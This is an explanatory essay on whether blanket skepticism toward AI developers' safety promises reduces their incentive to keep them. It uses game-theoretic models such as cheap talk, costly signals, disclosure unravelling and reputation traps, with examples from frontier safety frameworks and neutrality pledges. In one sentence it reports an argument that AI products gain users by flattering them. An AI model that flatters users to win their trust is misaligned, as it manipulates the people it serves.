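# How blanket skepticism of AI developers' safety claims affects the incentive to keep them

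## What does the argument say, and which promises is it about?

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish promises about how they will behave. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, to hold a model back if they can't make it safe enough, and to keep their chatbots from taking political sides. No law required most of these promises when the developers made them, and outsiders can check them only in part. One way to respond is blanket skepticism: giving every developer's promises the same low credence, whatever its record or evidence. (Credence is the probability someone puts on a claim, in this case the claim that the developer will do what it promised.)

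That looks like ordinary prudence. There is an argument, though, that it makes developers behave worse:

1. Keeping a promise costs the developer something, such as money, staff time or a delayed release.
2. Part of what the developer gets in return comes from being believed.
3. Under blanket skepticism, a developer that keeps its promises gets the same credence as one that breaks them.
4. So that part of the return vanishes.
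5. Developers therefore make fewer promises, or keep fewer of the ones they make.

Keeping a safety promise can be expensive. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of finishing one set of promised safeguards in time. A developer that delays a model also risks losing ground to competitors that don't.

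A developer whose promises are believed can get credit for keeping them and be embarrassed if it breaks them. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks developers' commitments, advises developers to announce and demonstrate their good actions, partly so that they get credit. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, and Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, think this promise "raised the reputational stakes" of going ahead without them. That kind of embarrassment depends on somebody having taken the promise seriously, because people who never believed it have less reason to feel let down.

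Being believed is only one of the reasons to keep a safety promise. A developer might also keep one because its managers fear a catastrophe, because a law now requires it, or because the promise helps its own teams plan. Disbelief changes the decision only when these other reasons aren't enough to justify the cost, but credit from outsiders would have made up the difference. The five steps above don't establish how many promises this applies to, which would require comparing the costs and returns of keeping them.

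An honest developer's advantage depends on the audience's discernment, the gap between how often it credits promises that developers keep and how often it credits promises that they break. A suspicious audience can still be very discerning, so the argument does not depend on low trust itself. An audience that believed every developer would also give the honest one no advantage, although developers would have every reason to go on making promises to it.

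### Silence and breach

The last step of the argument covers two outcomes. One is silence, where the developer promises less or words its promises so vaguely that nobody could show it had broken them. The other is breach, where it makes a promise and doesn't keep it.

Blanket skepticism can lead developers to break their promises or to stop making them, depending on how people react when they catch a developer breaking one. If the audience believes no promises and shrugs when they are broken, neither making a promise nor breaking it has consequences for the developer, so breach is more likely. If the audience believes no promises but still objects loudly to every breach, promising brings no credit and some risk, so the developer does best to say as little as possible.

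The evidence for silence also differs from the evidence for breach. Silence is partly visible in documents, because anyone can count published policies and compare this year's wording with last year's, but a promise that a developer considered and never made leaves no public trace. Breach happens mostly inside the company. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on their public disclosures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and noted that a company might be keeping a commitment without publishing any sign of it.

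Some cases fall between silence and breach. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pause promise, mainly because, it said, competitors had not bound themselves in the same way. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, found that the largest developers had weakened key commitments. Openly withdrawing a promise before it has required anything of the developer is a form of silence, because the developer is promising less from then on. But people who had relied on the promise may well see a breach. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's change, takes roughly this view, arguing that walking back a promise does harm even if it was never a hard commitment. If a developer withdraws a promise just as it is about to require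 something, the withdrawal is hard to distinguish from a breach.

### Frontier safety frameworks

The most detailed promises are in frontier safety frameworks. A framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will then apply. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. By December 2025 twelve developers had one, by the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

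Most frameworks are based on if-then commitments. The developer picks a dangerous capability as a threshold. If a model reaches it, certain safeguards must be in place, and if they aren't ready, the developer waits.

Karnofsky's worked example in the Carnegie Endowment primer concerns weapons of mass destruction. The threshold is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model can give such advice, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) well enough that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely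 to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs.

OpenAI's framework has the same structure. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until its safeguards and security meet a specified standard.

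A promise to act at a threshold depends heavily on who decides that a model has reached it. Nobody can hand novices a model and see whether they build a weapon, so developers use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology, and reason that a model which fails these could not help a novice build one. They can also leave a margin by acting when a threshold seems near. In 2025 several developers applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold (*International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). But the developer usually runs and interprets the tests, and there are no standardized external audits, so an outsider who sees no pause can't easily tell whether the model was below the threshold or the developer ignored evidence that it wasn't.

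Not all frameworks contain the full promise. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight. Some also have escape clauses. A footnote in Anthropic's old RSP allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards. Karnofsky, who by then was leading the rewrite of the RSP at Anthropic, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had been easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". So people can disagree about what a developer promised before they consider whether it kept the promise.

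Frameworks are no longer purely voluntary either. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so they cannot stay completely silent. If they breach it, they face legal risk whether or not the public believed them. The statute lists topics the framework must cover, but each developer describes its own approach to them and can still promise less.

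### Promises to governments

Developers have also made promises jointly, at the request of governments. In July 2023 seven companies agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and nine more signed over the following year. The first commitment was to red-team their models, which means having people attack them to find out what harm they could do. The companies agreed to use outsiders as well as their own staff, and one stated reason was "ensuring public confidence in AI". As Wang and colleagues point out, the White House created no mechanism to check whether the companies followed through, and voluntary measures of this kind carry no penalties.

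Sixteen organizations went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. They also promised to publish a safety framework, which would contain further promises, by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Silence and breach are therefore hard to separate, because a signatory that never published a framework has said nothing about its thresholds and has also broken its promise to publish. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty, compared with the twelve frameworks that METR counted.

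### Political neutrality

Pledges of political neutrality are about how a chatbot talks. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins, "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction." A month later, Anthropic said in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that its chatbot should avoid giving users unsolicited political opinions.

Being believed matters more directly for these pledges than for a promise about weapons. OpenAI says that people use ChatGPT to learn and explore ideas, and that this "only works if they trust ChatGPT to be objective". A user who assumes an answer is slanted gets less out of it, even if it is even-handed.

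Pledges about political bias are also more open to public checking. Anyone can ask a chatbot a political question and read the reply, whereas few people ever see a developer's tests for weapons-related risks. But Anthropic admits that there is no agreed definition of political bias, so two users can read the same reply and disagree about whether the company kept its pledge.

### What blanket skepticism is not

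People who distrust developers are often more selective than blanket skeptics. A useful test is whether they would believe a developer's safety claims more or less if its record or evidence changed.

Someone might trust Anthropic's promises less after it dropped the pause. Williams and Freund understand that reaction, and they expect Anthropic's ability to rebuild the trust to depend on whether it follows through on its new policy. Doubt of this kind is proportionate to a developer's record, so the developer has a good deal to gain from keeping its word.

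Demanding proof differs from blanket skepticism because somebody who asks for proof is offering to believe a developer that supplies it. Wang and colleagues, for example, want companies to disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. But the offer can be empty if the skeptic demands stronger evidence each time some arrives. It can also be empty if the developer can't safely publish the proof, such as the details of how it protects its weights from theft. Unless somebody trusted can inspect those details privately, a demand for public proof treats careful and careless developers alike, whatever the skeptic intended.

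Another kind of skepticism treats missing evidence as a bad sign. Wang and colleagues scored a company zero on any point where they found no adequate public documentation. This penalizes companies that do the work without publicizing it, but it pushes companies towards disclosure. It also distinguishes between companies, since their scores varied widely.

A hostile reading of developers' reports can also pass the test. *Fighting scope and frame control from the frontier labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls leniency towards developers' communication and research "an inapt mindset" given the stakes and the incentives, and urges a more adversarial response. A reader who follows this advice may catch more broken promises than a lenient one, and so have more discernment. Hostility becomes blanket skepticism when the results of checking no longer affect what the reader believes.

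### Whose belief could matter

A developer might want to convince several audiences, each of which makes different decisions. Customers decide whose products to use. Staff and job candidates decide where to work. Investors decide what to fund, and journalists decide what to report and how to describe it. Legislators and other officials decide what to require and whom to buy from. Officials may also dispute a promise in public. In 2025, for example, David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, and Fortune (2025) described the company as having to prove its neutrality. These audiences see different evidence and may disagree, so a developer can face blanket skepticism from one while another still pays attention to what it does.

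## When does being believed make a promise worth keeping?

A developer that promises to hold back a dangerous model decides twice, once when it publishes the promise and again, perhaps years later, when it has such a model and could sell it. A credible commitment is a promise that its maker will still find worth keeping when the time comes. The idea draws heavily on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining during the Cold War. He argued that people can gain by limiting their own future choices, because others then have a reason to believe them.

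Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this to governments, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to destroy them. One option is "tying hands", which means arranging to suffer more if you later break your word, for instance by giving it so publicly that breaking it would be embarrassing. They doubt embarrassment would be enough, because by then the gain from breaking the promise might be enormous, and the people in charge may have changed, or changed their minds.

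Both worries apply to developers. A developer gives up almost nothing by promising to pause while the dangerous model is hypothetical. By the time the model is finished, it might be worth billions of dollars, and the executives who made the promise may have left.

### Cheap talk

Many safety claims are as easy to make when they are false as when they are true. For example, careful and careless developers can both write "we take safety seriously."

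Cheap talk can be informative if the speaker has no reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a job applicant who tells an employer whether her ability is high or low. If she would be miserable in a job that didn't suit her, she'll tell the truth and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, she'll claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing.

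A developer that would lose a hospital's business over bad X-ray readings has some reason to be honest about whether its model can read X-rays. But every developer would like the public to think it is careful, whether or not it is.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker who wants to exaggerate a little can still be believed, but only if the message is vague. Suppose a developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and wants the audience to think the model is 0.1 safer than it is. The audience can't rely on an exact figure, because the developer would overstate it. But it can believe the developer when it says "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). On hearing "low", the audience assumes 0.15, the middle of that range, and on hearing "high", it assumes 0.65. A developer whose model is at 0.25 wants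 people to believe 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it says "low". If the developer wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no message would be credible.

The audience can also ignore everything the speaker says, however well their interests match. The speaker then has no reason to make its words fit the facts, so the audience is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, note that it exists no matter how much the speaker could have conveyed. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd in cases like the honest Sally's, because people who share a language normally start from what the words mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe that.

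Blanket skepticism about bare assurances is much like a babbling equilibrium in game theory, in which listeners ignore messages because they carry no information. Where developers have a strong reason to exaggerate, their assurances are uninformative, so a skeptic loses nothing by ignoring them. The argument against blanket skepticism therefore depends on promises backed by more than words.

### Costly signals

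A developer can show that it is sincere with a costly signal, an act that is credible because an insincere actor would lose more than it gained by doing it. Michael Spence's 1973 example was education. As Paul Milgrom summarizes it in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), talented people go to college to show employers how able they are. This works if studying is harder for less talented people.

An expensive action shows that a developer is careful only if a careless developer would lose more by taking it than the resulting trust is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that public trust is worth 100 to any developer. A careful developer would lose 20 by letting in outside evaluators, mostly in staff time, while a careless one would lose 150 because of what the evaluators would find. Only the careful developer will let them in, so the audience can tell the two apart. If both would lose only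 20, both would let the evaluators in and the audience would learn nothing.

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its definition is wider than Spence's, because it includes statements that are free to make but expensive to go back on. It distinguishes four mechanisms:

- Tying hands, such as a public commitment to test models.
- Sunk costs, which the sender pays at the start, such as a large investment in testing facilities.
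- Installment costs, which the sender goes on paying, such as sustained verification of its systems.
- Reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but can recover depending on what it does later. CSET's examples include investment in models whose workings people can interpret more easily.

A developer can tie its hands by making a public promise, but this depends on people objecting if it breaks the promise. The commitment is therefore weaker if the public has stopped listening, while a testing facility costs the developer the same amount either way.

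CSET gives as an example of installment costs Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, despite the possible loss of revenue. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* recommends costly signals for situations of low trust, which seems right if the distrustful audience can still change its mind when it sees a developer give something up. A blanket skeptic won't, so the developer makes the sacrifice without gaining the skeptic's trust.

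It can also be hard to tell how much a company gave up by acting cautiously. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, Anthropic published a 244-page report in April 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. The model was so good at hacking that Anthropic limited access to selected partners, to give defenders a head start. Holding it back looks expensive, but Gary Marcus points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the announcement, and that two months later the company added some guardrails and sold access to anyone.

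If withholding a model raises a company's valuation, an insincere developer has reason to withhold one too, so withholding is weak evidence of sincerity. But a sincere developer might also withhold a model until it had safeguards and then release it. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to know how much revenue Anthropic gave up in those two months and how much the safeguards improved safety.

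### The payoff condition

We can write the argument about blanket skepticism as a comparison between a developer's payoffs from keeping and breaking a promise. Let V be the value to the developer of getting credit for keeping it, in customers, recruits or goodwill from officials. The audience can't see everything, so it sometimes misjudges whether the developer kept the promise. The probability of getting credit is t_K for a developer that keeps the promise and t_B for one that breaks it. Let c be what the developer gives up by keeping the promise.

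S stands for any other reason to comply that doesn't depend on belief. It could be a fine for breaking the promise, or the managers' own fear of an accident. Counting S as a loss from breaking the promise, the payoffs are:

- Keep the promise: t_K × V − c
- Break the promise: t_B × V − S

The developer keeps its promise if the payoff from keeping it is at least as large, which rearranges to:

**(t_K − t_B)V + S ≥ c**

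The term in brackets is the audience's discernment. Because V multiplies it, the prospect of being believed gives developers an incentive to keep their promises only if the audience believes those who keep them more than those who break them.

Here is the condition with V = 100, c = 30 and S = 0. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real developer.

| Audience | t_K | t_B | Extra credit from keeping | Cost of keeping | Result |
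|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 0.80 | 0.20 | 60 | 30 | Keeps |
| Blanket trust | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5 | 30 | Breaks |
| Blanket skepticism | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5 | 30 | Breaks |

A developer has no incentive to keep a safety promise if its audience believes either every promise or none. With the trusting audience, it gets 90 by breaking the promise and 65 by keeping it. With the cynical audience, it gets 5 by breaking the promise and loses 20 by keeping it. The developer does much better with the trusting audience, but with either one it is 25 better off breaking the promise.

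So critics can strengthen the incentive to keep a promise by making a credulous public more suspicious. If they lower t_B from 0.90 to 0.20, and t_K only from 0.95 to 0.80, the promise becomes worth keeping. If they go on to lower t_K to 0.10, it is no longer worth keeping.

If S is 28, the left side is 5 + 28 = 33 even with the cynical audience. That is more than 30, so the developer keeps its promise. If the audience gave keepers and breakers exactly the same credence, the left side would be 28, just short of 30, and the developer would break its promise. Once S reaches 30, the developer complies whatever anyone believes. Blanket skepticism may therefore do little damage where legal penalties are large.

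A discerning audience isn't always sufficient either. In the example, such an audience makes keeping a promise worth 60 to the developer, so a promise that cost 30 to keep when it was made is no longer worth keeping if the cost rises to 70. Patell and Guest worry about this kind of growing temptation, and it applies most to promises about the most valuable models. The calculation covers only one promise, and a developer that expects to make many more may also care about its record.

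### What changes if users can check

In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) built a similar but more elaborate model. Over ten rounds, users decide whether to adopt an AI system and whether to pay to check it, while developers decide whether to make it safe. A developer earns 4 each time a user adopts, pays 0.5 to make the system safe, and faces a penalty of 0.1 if it sells an unsafe one.

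The penalty for being unsafe is small and the same in each of the following cases. If users always adopt and never check, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round and an unsafe one earns 3.9, so being unsafe is more profitable. If users never adopt, a safe developer loses 0.5 and gains nothing from being safe. If users check and stop using a system once they find it unsafe, the safe developer still earns 3.5 per round, while the unsafe one earns 3.9 only once and averages 0.39 per round.

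Because checking on developers has a cost, users are tempted to skip it once developers have behaved well. When Bashir and colleagues simulated the model, developers settled on safety if the checking cost was low. At a cost of 0.5, safety rose and collapsed in cycles. At a cost of 1, users adopted without checking, developers took advantage of them, and users then stopped using the technology.

Refusing to use a product is much more drastic than disbelieving its maker's promises. A person can use a chatbot every day while disbelieving everything its developer says about safety, and that disbelief may do the developer very little harm. In the payoff condition, V would be small for such a customer, so the developer would have little incentive to keep its promises even if the customer could tell perfectly which ones it had kept.

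Most users also couldn't check a developer's tests for biological weapons if they wanted to. They might be able to judge whoever does the checking. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, add regulators to a model of this kind. The advantage a developer gets from being safe is

uxz − c

where u is the penalty for being unsafe, x the share of users who trust AI systems, z the share of regulators who do their job, and c the cost of safety. If no users trust, or no regulators enforce, the advantage is negative, however severe the penalty. And since enforcement costs money, the regulators in the basic model always do better by cutting corners.

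Alalawi and colleagues then let users base their trust on the regulator's record. Regulators with a bad reputation now lose out, so they enforce the rules and developers comply, provided that regulating isn't too expensive. Users could therefore judge a few regulators instead of every developer, although somebody still has to find out which regulators are reliable.

### Whether to announce a promise at all

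The payoff condition assumes that the developer has already made a promise. Suppose instead that it will do the safety work anyway and is deciding whether to say so publicly. The cost of the work doesn't affect this decision, because the developer will pay it either way. But if the developer announces a target, it might miss that target.

Let f be the chance of falling short, H the penalty for a publicly broken promise, and t the chance that the audience gives credit for one that the developer keeps. The expected gain from announcing is:

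**(1 − f)tV − fH**

The values f = 0.2, V = 100 and H = 150 are again illustrative. With an audience that usually gives credit (t = 0.8), the developer expects 64 in credit and 30 in penalties, so it gains 34 by announcing. With a distrustful audience (t = 0.1), it expects only 8 in credit against the same 30 in penalties. It would lose 22 by announcing, so it stays silent about work it is really doing. Announcing breaks even at t = 0.375.

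A credulous audience does no harm here, since at t = 0.95 the developer gains 46 by announcing, more than it gains with the discerning audience. Credulity encourages developers to make promises but not to keep them, whereas cynicism discourages both.

This result depends on the audience judging failures harshly while giving little credit for success. At t = 0.1, the developer would announce if H were below 40. The developer could also reduce f by promising something easier. With f = 0.05 and the original penalty, it gains 2 by announcing even to the distrustful audience, although an easier promise would presumably earn less credit. Distrusted developers would therefore probably make some promises, but bland ones.

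### When suspicion makes companies more open

A well-known result in economics seems to point the other way. As *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) summarizes it, firms have an overriding incentive to disclose the quality of their products, because rational consumers would otherwise assume the worst. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the result in 1981, and Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied decision makers who depend on people with a stake in the decision.

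Suppose five developers run the same test of their safeguards and score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each can publish its score or keep quiet, but none can fake it.

1. At first the audience assumes that a silent developer is average, a 50. The developers with 90 and 70 publish, because they look better that way.
2. The silent developers now average 30, and the audience realizes this. The developer with 50 publishes.
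3. The remaining two average 20, so the one with 30 publishes.
4. Only the developer with 10 is left, and everyone can work out its score.

Economists call this unravelling. It happens in one step if the audience treats any silent developer as a 10 from the beginning. This kind of suspicion forces even mediocre developers to speak.

But the audience has to believe the published scores. If it dismisses those too, the developer with 90 gains nothing by publishing, and all five might as well stay silent. Skepticism therefore helps when the audience doubts anything a developer could prove and hasn't, but is willing to accept the proof. This lowers t_B while leaving t_K high. Skepticism that also discounts the proof lowers both, which is harmful. Even an extremely suspicious audience can help if it accepts proof. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026), the sender has only a limited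 ability to misreport, and a receiver who is as skeptical as possible learns everything the sender found out.

It is less clear how much of this applies to AI developers. Nobody can verify a promise about the future, such as "We will pause if the model is dangerous", when the developer makes it. But unravelling can apply to evidence of what a developer has already done, such as test results or outside evaluators' reports, and that evidence may then make its promises more believable.

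The audience also has to know that the developer has something to disclose. In Jiang (2025), in *Disclosure models*, a set of lecture slides on financial reporting, managers with sufficiently bad news can keep quiet because investors give them some benefit of the doubt. A developer that hasn't published a test result may never have run the test. (One response is to treat not running it as equally bad, which gives developers a reason to run it.)

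Assuming the worst about silence is also unfair to a developer whose evidence, such as its security details, is too dangerous to publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers what to make public when outside evaluators work inside a developer. If the public learns nothing about the review, it can't judge the review's quality or conclusions, or press the developer to fix anything. Announcing only that a review took place isn't much better. The evaluators could instead publish a standard rating, or a full report after giving the developer a limited time to correct errors and ask for redactions. Then the public could reasonably hold total silence against a developer without demanding its secrets.

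Customers may also not care enough about the evidence. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* argues that developers can increase use of their products more by making them seem trustworthy, including by flattering users, than by helping users verify anything. If that's right, honest developers have less to gain from disclosure than the five-developer example suggests.

### What people do in the laboratory

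Experiments on disclosure support only part of the theory. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) paired people in a game where a sender held private information and could reveal it to a receiver or stay silent. Senders revealed favorable information, as the theory predicts, but withheld less favorable information. This worked because receivers weren't skeptical enough about silence, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders who expected receivers to be lenient withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average.

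This is some evidence that people aren't generally too suspicious. At least when strangers play for small sums, more suspicion of silence seems likely to make them disclose more. A member of the public who never finds out what a developer withheld doesn't get the repeated feedback either.

Cheap talk is more informative in the laboratory than theory predicts. Knapp and Stelzeneder (2026), in *The impact of misinformation on consumer choices*, gave 200 people envelopes, half of them empty and half containing $5. Each sender earned $3 if the receiver opened the envelope instead of selling it unopened. Full envelopes automatically carried a true label, but senders could also label an empty one as containing $5, with no fine for lying. Senders with empty envelopes therefore had a financial incentive to lie, and if they had all done so, receivers could have learned nothing from the label.

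When the envelope was empty, 57 percent of senders lied, so a $5 label raised the chance that the money was there from 50 to 64 percent. A receiver who ignored the labels would have lost useful information. In a pilot with a $5 bonus, 73 percent lied. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is in the direction one would expect if people dislike lying and will do it for enough money. It's unclear whether people writing on behalf of a company, with much more at stake, feel the same reluctance.

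In Knapp and Stelzeneder's model, senders also lie more when receivers are more willing to open the envelope, which is the same problem as blanket trust in the payoff condition. The actual receivers guessed on average that 56 percent of senders had lied, which was almost exactly right, but individual guesses varied widely. Knapp and Stelzeneder told some receivers the true figure, gave others a tool for working out the odds, and gave a third group both. None of these interventions significantly reduced mistakes overall, though some helped men, highly educated people and those who did well on a reasoning test.

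## Can distrust make itself true?

The payoff condition describes what a developer will do given what its audience believes, but those beliefs also depend on what developers do. Suppose people distrust a developer, so it has no reason to keep its promises and breaks them. Its record will then show that the distrust was correct, even though the developer might have kept the same promises if people had expected it to.

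Economists have worked out when distrust can sustain itself like this, and there is some evidence from markets and experiments, though none of it concerns AI.

### The reputation trap

Levine (2021), in *The Reputation Trap*, models an actor that lasts for many periods and meets new people in each one. It is easiest to think of a company and its customers. Each period goes like this:

1. The company decides whether to make an effort, which costs it c.
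2. Customers decide whether to do business with it, without knowing whether it made the effort. They gain if it did and lose if it didn't.
3. The company earns 1 if customers do business with it and 0 if they stay away.
4. The next customers may find out whether the company made the effort. They always find out if the previous customers did business with it. If the previous customers stayed away, they find out with probability π.

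A few companies always make the effort and a few never do, whatever people think of them. The rest, which Levine calls normal, do whatever is most profitable. A company survives to the next period with probability δ. Otherwise a new company, usually of the same type, replaces it without customers noticing.

Customers do business with a company only if the latest news about it is good. If there is no news, they stay away, because the lack of news means earlier customers stayed away, presumably for a reason.

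A normal company that customers trust will make the effort if c is less than δ, the chance that it survives to enjoy their continued trust. A distrusted company, however, has to bear c in every period until somebody notices. In each period, it has a chance δπ of surviving and being noticed and a chance 1 − δ of not surviving, and if neither happens, it has to try again. The chance that somebody notices in time is therefore δπ/(1 − δ + δπ), and the effort is worthwhile only if c is lower than that.

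The company is in a reputation trap if the effort is worthwhile when people trust it but not when they don't:

**δ > c > δπ/(1 − δ + δπ)**

If δ = 0.9 and c = 0.6, the company can expect to last ten periods, and behaving well costs 60 percent of what it earns from being trusted. If customers trust it and it behaves well, it makes 0.4 per period, or 4 in total. If it cheats, it makes 1 immediately and then loses its customers, so it chooses to behave well.

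If customers distrust it, the result depends on π:

| π | Chance that somebody notices in time | Expected cost of trying | Expected gain | What a distrusted company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.2 | 1.9 | Gives up |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.1 | 3.3 | Behaves well |

If the company's chance of gaining trust in each period (π) is 0.1, it would pay 0.6 per period for an average of 5.3 periods, or about 3.2 in total. In return, it would have a 47 percent chance of gaining trust worth 4, an expected benefit of about 1.9, so it would lose on average. If π is 0.5, it would pay for an average of only 1.8 periods and would probably gain trust. The company breaks even when π is one in six.

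With π = 0.1, two identical companies can behave in opposite ways because of something that happened long before either existed. The customers who distrust their company are right that it cheats, and they would believe good news about it if they received any, so they aren't prejudiced or careless.

Other economists had already shown that traps like this were possible, but their models also allowed better outcomes, and it was unclear which to expect. Levine found a range of costs for which the trap is the only equilibrium. In the example with π = 0.1, the range runs from about 0.5 to 0.9, so it includes our company. (At π = 0.5, good behavior is the only equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, but there may be others in which they do.)

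Blanket skepticism is worse than the distrust in Levine's model, because a blanket skeptic doesn't respond to good news. This has the same effect as setting π to zero, which makes the threshold zero too. A distrusted company would then have no reputational reason to behave well, even if it had to give up very little to do so.

The trap ends when a company behaves well for reasons of its own. People may take a long time to notice, but once they do, trust returns, and later companies have a reason to preserve it. Levine points out that temporary pressure to be honest can therefore have lasting effects. If a law forced developers to keep their safety promises for several years, and the public noticed, developers might keep them even after the law expired.

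### Checking that works without trust

Asking customers to be more trusting wouldn't get a company out of the trap, because the company isn't making the effort and customers who dealt with it would lose. Someone has to be able to see good behavior before anyone relies on it, which in the model means raising π. Outside evaluators could do this for AI developers if they inspected those the public distrusts as well as those it trusts. Levine also notes that the trap disappears if customers can see the company's effort before deciding whether to deal with it.

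The trap depends on people learning more about a company they trust than about one they don't. This makes sense for a shop. If each purchase has a 10 percent chance of revealing how the shop behaves, twenty purchases together have an 88 percent chance of revealing it at least once. But people won't learn how a chatbot's developer tests for weapons-related risks, however much they use the chatbot. Journalists and critics may even look harder at a developer they distrust.

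If bad behavior becomes known slowly even when business is good, the opposite of a trap can result. Levine describes other models in which companies exploit good reputations and work to repair bad ones.

A more basic problem is that a developer may break promises about what happens inside the company even when the public trusts it. Suppose people trust a developer until they learn of a broken promise, and have only a 10 percent chance per period of learning about one. With the same δ and c as before, a developer that breaks its promises earns 1 per period for an average of 5.3 periods. That is more than the 4 it would get by keeping them, so it breaks them. It would keep them only if the chance of exposure were above one in six, the same figure that a distrusted company needed.

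In that case, more checking would help, but more trust wouldn't. The public can more easily check promises of political neutrality, so π is probably much higher for them. A developer should therefore find it easier to recover from a poor reputation for neutrality than from a poor reputation for internal testing.

### When a whole group shares a reputation

Levine's company suffers for what it or its predecessors did, but an AI developer might also suffer for what its competitors did. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, starts by observing that people judge a group member partly by the group's average behavior when they can't see that member's own record clearly. The group's reputation wouldn't matter if people could see everyone's record perfectly, and no member would have a reason to protect it if they could see nothing about individuals.

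Tirole's model has three types of people: some are always honest, some always cheat, and opportunists do whatever benefits them most. In an example with invented numbers, 20 out of 100 suppliers are always honest, 10 always cheat and 70 are opportunists. Half of those who cheat have clean records because nobody caught them. Buyers give a supplier their best contracts only if they are at least 75 percent sure that it's honest.

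- If the opportunists are honest, 95 suppliers look clean and 90 of them are. Buyers can be 95 percent sure of a supplier with a clean record, so a clean record is valuable and opportunists protect theirs.
- If the opportunists cheat, 60 suppliers look clean and only 20 of them are. Buyers can be only 33 percent sure, so nobody with a clean record gets the best contracts, and opportunists have no reason to keep one.

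Both situations can persist. In the second, as Tirole puts it, general suspicion "makes honesty a low-yield investment". Better information would end the second situation. If only 5 percent of cheats looked clean, buyers could be 83 percent sure that a clean-looking supplier was honest, even if all the opportunists cheated, and honesty would be profitable again.

A single bad episode can permanently move a group from the first situation to the second. Suppose that one year the temptation is so great that every opportunist cheats. They now have stained records and less to lose, so they go on cheating. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but buyers can't distinguish them from older suppliers who cheated and got away with it. If newcomers expect the suspicion to last long enough, they cheat too, and the next newcomers inherit the suspicion. A short crackdown doesn't fix this, because suspicion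 takes several honest periods to fade. Tirole presents this as an example and doesn't claim that it holds in general.

This model comes closest to describing skepticism about AI developers as a group. If the public thinks less of all developers after hearing that one broke a safety promise, each developer gains less from keeping a good record. A new developer that wants to be careful might conclude that nobody will believe it anyway.

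But the model fits a handful of famous companies badly. In the model, newcomers inherit suspicion because buyers can't tell who is new, whereas anyone can look up when an AI company was founded. Journalists and graders also report on developers by name, so people have the information to treat Anthropic and Meta differently, at least where their published policies differ.

A company's fame is less useful when its behavior is hidden. Most people have heard of Google, but few know how thoroughly it tested its latest model. So collective reputation probably matters most for promises that outsiders can't check, and among people who don't follow what each company did.

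Tirole also considers a group that can expel its members. Car buyers don't know who built their car, but the manufacturer can fire a careless worker to protect its brand. AI developers can't expel a careless competitor from the industry, so each may suffer for behavior it can't stop.

### Innocent companies after a scandal

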